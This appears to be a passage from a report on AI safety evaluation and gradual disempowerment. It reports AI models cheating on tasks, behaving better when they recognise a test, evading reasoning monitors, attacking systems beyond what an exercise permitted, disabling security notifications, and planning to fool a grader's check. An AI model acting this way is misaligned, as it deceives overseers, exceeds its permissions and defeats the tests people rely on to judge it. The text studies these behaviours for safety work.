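OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the strongest model the company had broadly released by that September, makes a similar distinction. It defines "metagaming" as any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" as the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure.

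### How often models notice a test

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a project with OpenAI to train models not to scheme. The researchers taught o3 and o4-mini to reason about anti-scheming principles before acting, then tested in artificial situations whether the models would act covertly to achieve some goal. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Both organisations warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results.

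If training left o3 as inclined to act covertly as before, the model must have noticed the test and behaved well in about 97% of the runs where it would otherwise have misbehaved (12.6 ÷ 13). Recognition seems unlikely to account for that much, so the training probably reduced the inclination itself, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

The two organisations also examined an experimental training run in which signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. That training focused on capabilities, so the rise looks more like a by-product of better reasoning than a reaction to any safeguard. It is only one run, but later models show the same trend. OpenAI's November system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026)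 reported that signs of awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to near American levels in a few months.

The rate depends heavily on the setting, as the figures in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra show.

| Setting | Runs in which the written reasoning showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests, slightly lower effort | 41.1% |
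| OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work | 9.6% |
| The original staff work, done by several earlier models | 0.76% |

The simulation replays real tasks and uses another model to imitate the tools' replies. Astra took it for a test far less often than it did Apollo's scenarios, which suggests that developers can make tests harder to recognise. They may have to keep doing so. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

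A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it notices tests, because it may notice one without writing that down, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from prompts typical of real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal activity therefore contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but this result does not show that the models use it.

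Silent recognition matters more than the percentages in the table. As with the shutdown tests, 1,000 runs without a failure only put an upper limit of about 0.3% on a model's true rate of misbehaviour. If the model recognised the test in half the runs and would have behaved well in those whatever its inclinations, only the other 500 are informative, and the limit rises to a tolerable 0.6%. If it silently recognised the test in 950 runs, the limit is about 6%. The analyst cannot tell which case applies. Apollo Research judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

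### Whether noticing changes anything

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change only what the model believes about being observed. Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave when researchers tempted it. Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found that only five of 25 models changed their compliance by more than one percentage point, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness in the written reasoning had little effect on behaviour.

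In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a newer preprint that found bigger gaps. Researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested that someone might monitor their answers, by 5 to 50 percentage points on average. The gap varied with both the model and the value, but the researchers worded each rule differently, so they can't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. Even for one model, there is therefore no single answer to whether it adapts to monitoring.

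Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's "Respecting Warnings" test checks whether a model looks for a way around a barrier, such as a message denying it access. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on this test with their behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The biggest factor was what the models thought the test was for. When they guessed correctly, they respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was testing whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, they respected the warning only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook it for one of those instructions.

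Hsu and Arnesen matched the test to real cases only roughly, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says the test is still useful for ranking models. But the result rules out simply assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests and adding a safety margin.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

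METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts a strategy as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or breaks the rules of the task. The result depended on how METR treated those runs. The table's middle column gives an invented example of ten long tasks, of which a model solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. The last column gives METR's estimates.

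| How the analyst treats cheating | Invented example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leaves those runs out | 4 of 6 (67%) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| As success | 8 of 10 (80%) | Over 270 hours |

None of the rules is clearly right. Counting those tasks as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of them honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide.

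Suppose a developer applies stricter precautions to any agent with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The rating could also change with no change in ability. If the model in the invented example stopped cheating and solved three of those four tasks, its score under the usual rule would rise from 40% to 70%. A brake's stopping distance doesn't have this problem, because a brake can pass the test only by stopping the vehicle in time.

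This case shows that capability thresholds don't entirely avoid the question of how an AI system is inclined to behave. METR considered none of its three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

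METR found the model's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to hide them. This reasoning would make no sense for a passive hazard, which cannot learn to hide its faults.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* soon reported lower rates for those companies' models. In independent tests by the company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On these figures, the OpenAI and Anthropic models are preferable, but we can't tell from a low rate alone whether a model is honest or recognises traps.

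One small experiment tried to tell them apart. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task came from a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also rarely took the shortcuts in most of the benchmark's other tasks, yet it seemed to exploit weak graders and overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested the line on only one task and calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, the model improved most where it could most easily recognise a trap.

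### Reasoning that is harder to read

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions whether it is misbehaving. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less of it. The gap was much smaller when the two models reasoned at similar length. Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

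Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model almost never got past a specialised monitor with access to its full reasoning and actions, but it sometimes kept the company's regular monitoring system from raising its most urgent alarm. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for a difficult task inside unrelated text.

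OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade its monitors. Such tests measure whether the model can evade monitors, not whether being monitored leads it to try. But the system card mentions some cases in which merely knowing about a monitor led Astra to try to evade it, which OpenAI had not seen in GPT-5.6 Sol.

The shorter reasoning may not be an adaptation. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew along with its ability to solve problems without written reasoning. A safeguard can therefore become less effective because the model improved, even if the model did not adapt to it. Either way, a controllability rating that relies on a monitor reading the model's reasoning applies to the model that engineers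 tested and may be wrong for the next one.

### Reasons to doubt that models plan against safeguards

Much of this evidence comes from situations that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other models simulated everything Astra touched. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked software suppliers outside the exercise. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The drop suggests a loose reading of permission more than a determined plan.

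Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacked only because it knew that nothing was real, which would make the result much weaker evidence of danger. It adds that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do. A model that excuses its actions this way is dangerous even if it would never knowingly attack a real target.

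An agent can also defeat a safeguard without planning to. Infobae describes a case in which a user told an agent at OpenAI not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off.

The largest sample, OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, is reassuring about long-term plans. The monitor found no act by either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol that belonged to a broader misaligned plan, though a model that hid its plans well would produce the same result. Astra did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model showed awareness of a test, so openly recognizing a test doesn't explain it.

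The July 2026 incident is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI did not design the test to tempt agents into attacking another company. The agents tried to find out how to fool a check they thought the scorer made. The check didn't exist, but they were still planning against what they took to be a safeguard.

### Evolving hazards that sometimes plan

The evidence supports treating present AI systems as evolving hazards from one version to the next, and the most capable ones as strategic hazards within a single task. Fable 5.2's pattern is what selection would produce if training removed only the cheating that traps catch, although peralice's experiment can't show the cause. The July incident is the best evidence of planning within a task. There is no comparable evidence that a model keeps a hidden aim from one task to the next and waits for a safe moment to act on it.

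Present systems already adapt enough to undermine some ratings. Likelihood ratings are unreliable if they come from counting misbehaviour in tests the system can recognise. Comparing two generations of a system on the same test is also unreliable if the newer one recognises the test more often. Controllability classes may be wrong where they depend on a monitor. Severity classes are unaffected, because how severe a harm is does not depend on what the system knows about its overseers.

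Guidewords and the four types of unsafe control action contain no likelihoods, so they remain mostly useful even if an AI system behaves differently in tests, unless a team uses test results to remove an entry from its list. If an agent never opened a customer's records too early in 1,000 trials, the team can record that result beside the entry, along with how often the agent appeared to detect that it was in a trial, and keep the lock on the database.

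## Can these schemes register harm that builds up without a failure?

HAZOP users look for deviations from the design intent, such as an AI agent opening a customer's records too early, and ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. Gradual disempowerment may involve neither. For example, a firm may sensibly hand its accounts to AI and get the service it paid for. If its competitors do the same, the harm appears only in the combined effect of their decisions. Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees and event trees partly because both assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

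### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligence taking over the world's resources to make paperclips. On the accumulative route, many smaller AI harms weaken society over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

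She describes the accumulative route in four stages. Small disturbances start in several places, such as a trading error or a bug in one model. They spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military. They then amplify one another, for example when one AI system builds on another's mistakes. Eventually society reaches a threshold at which one more small shock causes sudden, drastic change.

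Her illustration takes place in 2040. By then, faked videos have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow, and people who no longer trust what they read can't agree on how to recover. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

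Harms can be dangerous together even if none looks dangerous alone. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, and each of five harms lowers that limit by 3 units a year. After five years, one harm alone would lower the limit to 85, but all five together would lower it to 25 (100 − 5 × 5 × 3). A 30-unit blackout, which would have been a nuisance at the start, would now exceed the limit. Kasirzadeh also expects the harms to amplify one another, which would make the collapse come sooner.

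The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a failure that an engineer could record. But an engineer who assessed only the attack would probably assume a healthy society and underestimate the damage. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a trigger, so a taxonomy that puts both scenarios under "gradual" hides a practical difference. Better protection for power grids might at least postpone Kasirzadeh's collapse, but gradual disempowerment involves no attack to block.

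Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic supports her claim that harm can spread fast, but not her claim that the collapse could be irreversible, since the world recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the real world is this complex and calls for monitoring of critical thresholds, but doesn't say where they lie. Without that information, a regulator could watch the limit in the example fall from 100 to 25 and not know when to act.

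### Would people let it happen?

Critics of gradual disempowerment mostly doubt that people would lose their influence without noticing or fighting back. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the scenario convincing only if the AI systems are misaligned or if a few people end up with the power. People who lose their wages needn't become poor if they own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax any wages that AI systems do earn.

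Davidson accepts that most people might still lose out, because only some own much capital. But he doesn't see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would lose control of AI that did what they wanted. They could ask a truthful AI system what was about to happen to them, and they are few enough to agree to stop it. He guesses that a world in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough, and he found the scenario more convincing after trying to argue for it.

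In a comment on the essay, Kulveit replied that both property and taxes depend on state enforcement. Davidson answered that they already do. Another commenter, writing on Kulveit's behalf, explained what would change by comparing a worker who loses her savings, and can still earn a living, with a pensioner who loses his pension and can't. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a government needs productive citizens when it lives on their taxes, but not when it hands out income from AI. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit calls it a "shell game" when critics rely on the state to solve the economic problem, because this only moves the burden of preserving human influence to another system.

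Kulveit thinks that people nominally in charge of a large institution often serve it more than they control it. His example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through a civil war, an execution and an overthrow, which looks more like a violent takeover. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it, but it is poor evidence that leaders lose power without open conflict.

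In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios both treat technology as the driving force and include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People's expectations can change what happens, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people expected AI to take away their influence, they might organise against it long before it did.

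"Only" is too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider regulation, redistribution and protest. They argue that each could fail or backfire. For example, companies could lobby against rules meant to restrain them, as tobacco companies did. But this doesn't show that resistance would fail, and Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about how people might fight back. His own view isn't reassuring either, since he thinks some of the most serious disruption could come from how people react to the expectation of advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

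These disagreements matter for judging how likely the scenario is and who would hold power at the end, but they matter less for whether a safety team would see it coming. In Davidson's version, a few owners and officials keep their power, but everyone else could still lose theirs through a long series of legal and reasonable decisions. Since none of this requires a misaligned AI system, testing each system for misalignment wouldn't reveal it.

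### Drift towards the boundary

Safety engineers studied a smaller version of this problem long before. In 1997 the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place inside three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff can't cope with the workload if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways of working. Both pressures push the work towards the third boundary, which people often can't see until they cross it. An investigator may then blame whoever took the last step, even though it was no bigger than the steps before it.

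Suppose a software engineer has ten hours a week to review code written by AI agents. With 40 changes a week, she can spend 15 minutes on each. If the agents get faster and submit 200 changes, she has three minutes for each. Nobody has decided to weaken the review, and the company still meets its rule that a person must check every change.

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) helps analysts look for this kind of drift. They list the activities a system needs, called functions, and describe each one by up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold before it starts, the resources it uses, what controls it, and its timing. The output of one function may supply one of the other aspects of a second function. For example, a safety team's output might be a list of permissions that controls what an agent does. Analysts use these links to ask what would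 happen if several functions varied at once, each within acceptable limits. The method takes its name from resonance in physics, where small pushes at the right moments can send a swing very high.

### Six functions and four patterns

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the same imaginary AI company they had studied with STPA. Four of their six functions are everyday activities: a developer works with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, the company checks the code and adds it to its software, and monitors review what the agent did. The other two supply the computers and set the company's policies, and they treat both as stable during a single coding task. They found four patterns in which ordinary variation could lead to a loss of control.

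In correlated drift, the company relaxes several safeguards over weeks or months. It grants exceptions to its permission rules and removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while its review requirements stay the same as the volume of code grows. Each decision makes sense, but pressure to be productive, fatigue from false alarms and growing trust in the agent all lead the company to loosen its safeguards. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If each check drifts until it misses 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through. Someone looking at any one check would see only that its misses had tripled, although 27 times as many harmful changes were reaching the software.

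In another pattern, the company replaces the model and behaviour may change overnight, but the monitoring still reflects the old model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which shows how this could happen.

Codebase saturation takes longer. The agent reads the company's existing code before writing more, so each change it makes influences the next. After some months, it has written many of the tests and documents that define normal behaviour. If the agent tends to overlook a certain kind of error, it may write tests that don't check for it.

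In anchored review, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code. She then tends to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

Only correlated drift and codebase saturation clearly build up over time. Replacing a model causes a sudden change, and anchoring could affect even the first review. FRAM is therefore a method for finding harm that occurs without any part failing, a wider category than gradual harm.

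Carlucci and colleagues also report two patterns that they discarded. In one, the agent smuggled out data through the side effects of its work, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, in which the control infrastructure decayed, was an ordinary software quality problem. The four remaining patterns are more credible because the researchers didn't accept everything the method produced.

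The evidence is still thin. FRAM requires analysts to observe how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, which describe how companies intend the work to go. They haven't confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs in a real company. FRAM also assumes that technology varies little, which isn't true of AI agents, so they set that assumption aside. They used a language model to help identify the links between functions and suggest patterns, and they warn that this could have skewed which patterns they considered.

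FRAM also assumes that people and systems do their best in imperfect conditions and that nobody deliberately works against the controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face violated that assumption when they tried to fool a check they thought the scorer made. Gradual disempowerment seems to fit the assumption better, because it doesn't require AI systems to plot against anyone. But a company that lobbies against the rules that restrain it is also working against a control, so FRAM would cover only part of that scenario too.

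Another part of the study suggests why drift might continue uncorrected. Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for gaps in AI developers' published safety frameworks. The documents identify someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can restrict it, and it's unclear from them who updates the rules for permissions and sandboxes. Companies may have such people without mentioning them publicly. If they have no such people, a reviewer could approve each change separately while nobody is responsible for the combined effect.

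### Gradual disempowerment in the five schemes

Suppose gradual disempowerment takes 40 years in one country. By year 5, most firms have replaced their accountants with AI but could still hire people again. By year 15, too few people can do the work for firms to switch back safely. By year 25, people live well and still vote, but they have lost any real influence and can't regain it. By year 40, AI systems have outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford food. Kulveit and colleagues call the stage at year 25 "relative" disempowerment and the stage at year 40 "absolute". Depending on the scheme, an analyst would first have something to record at very different points in this invented timeline.

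| Scheme | First entry | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | Year 25 | Unrecoverable dystopia |
| What breaks and why nobody stopped it | Year 5 or earlier | Spread through competition; failure to coordinate |
| HAZOP | Between years 5 and 15, if a team has stated the right intent; otherwise never | "Less", then "no" |
| STPA | About year 15 | Dependence that prevents a safe shutdown |
| ISO 26262 | Never | No grade |

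Sorting by outcome works only once the loss looks permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic way to restore it, and in year 15 of the example neither loss is clear. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event", so the slow version could end in one of Ord's classes without meeting his definition of a catastrophe.

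Avin and colleagues' dimensions allow the earliest record of growing harm, because analysts can note competitive pressure and a failure to coordinate before anyone has lost anything. But analysts could have noted both when firms adopted spreadsheets, so the scheme also produces many false alarms, and it offers no way to distinguish them from real warnings.

A HAZOP team that examined one firm would find no deviation, because the firm intended to replace its accountants. To detect the harm, the team would have to state a limit that applies to every task, like the speed limit on Guiochet's robot. The limit might be that people can always take back a decision they have handed to AI. The guide word "less" would then prompt the team to ask whether enough people could still do the work, and "no" would cover the stage at which nobody could. This works for a firm or a government department. An economy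 has no designer to say what it is for, so it is much less clear who would state the intent or act on the result.

STPA gives a more precise warning. Barrett and colleagues note that the losses in an STPA study can include economic collapse or authoritarian control, so analysts could also list the loss of human influence. In year 5, a manager who found a serious fault in the accounting system could safely switch it off. By year 15, switching it off would leave nobody to pay the staff, and leaving it on would let the fault continue, so the same command would be unsafe both to give and to withhold. An analyst who repeated the study every few years would see this change, which a single study in year 5 wouldn't show, and would know roughly when the firm could no longer switch the system off safely.

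Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of dependence as one of their eight hazards, but they link none of their four FRAM patterns to it. Their FRAM analysis therefore omits the pattern closest to gradual disempowerment, even though it is the analysis best suited to finding it. STPA is also harder to apply beyond a single firm, because an economy has no single controller.

ISO 26262 grades only hazards caused by malfunctions, and nothing malfunctions in this scenario, so it gets no grade at any stage. Even if engineers ignored that rule, its first grade would be a D (3 + 4 + 3 = 10) in year 40, 15 years after people had lost the power to do anything about it.

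Analysts need repeated measurements to notice the change earlier. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers regularly report how long they take to respond to alerts, how much agent-written code there is per reviewer, and the number and age of accumulated exceptions to the permission rules. Developers would publish only summaries and give the full figures to an auditor, because the details could help an attacker. For society as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

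These figures would show a trend, but not when to stop. If AI systems make 60% of a company's major decisions, people might still be able to resume making all of those decisions, or none. A firm could test this directly by having its staff run the payroll without AI for a week each year. If the work took two days longer each year than the year before, managers would know that the firm was losing the ability to go back, even though the staff had always finished the work.
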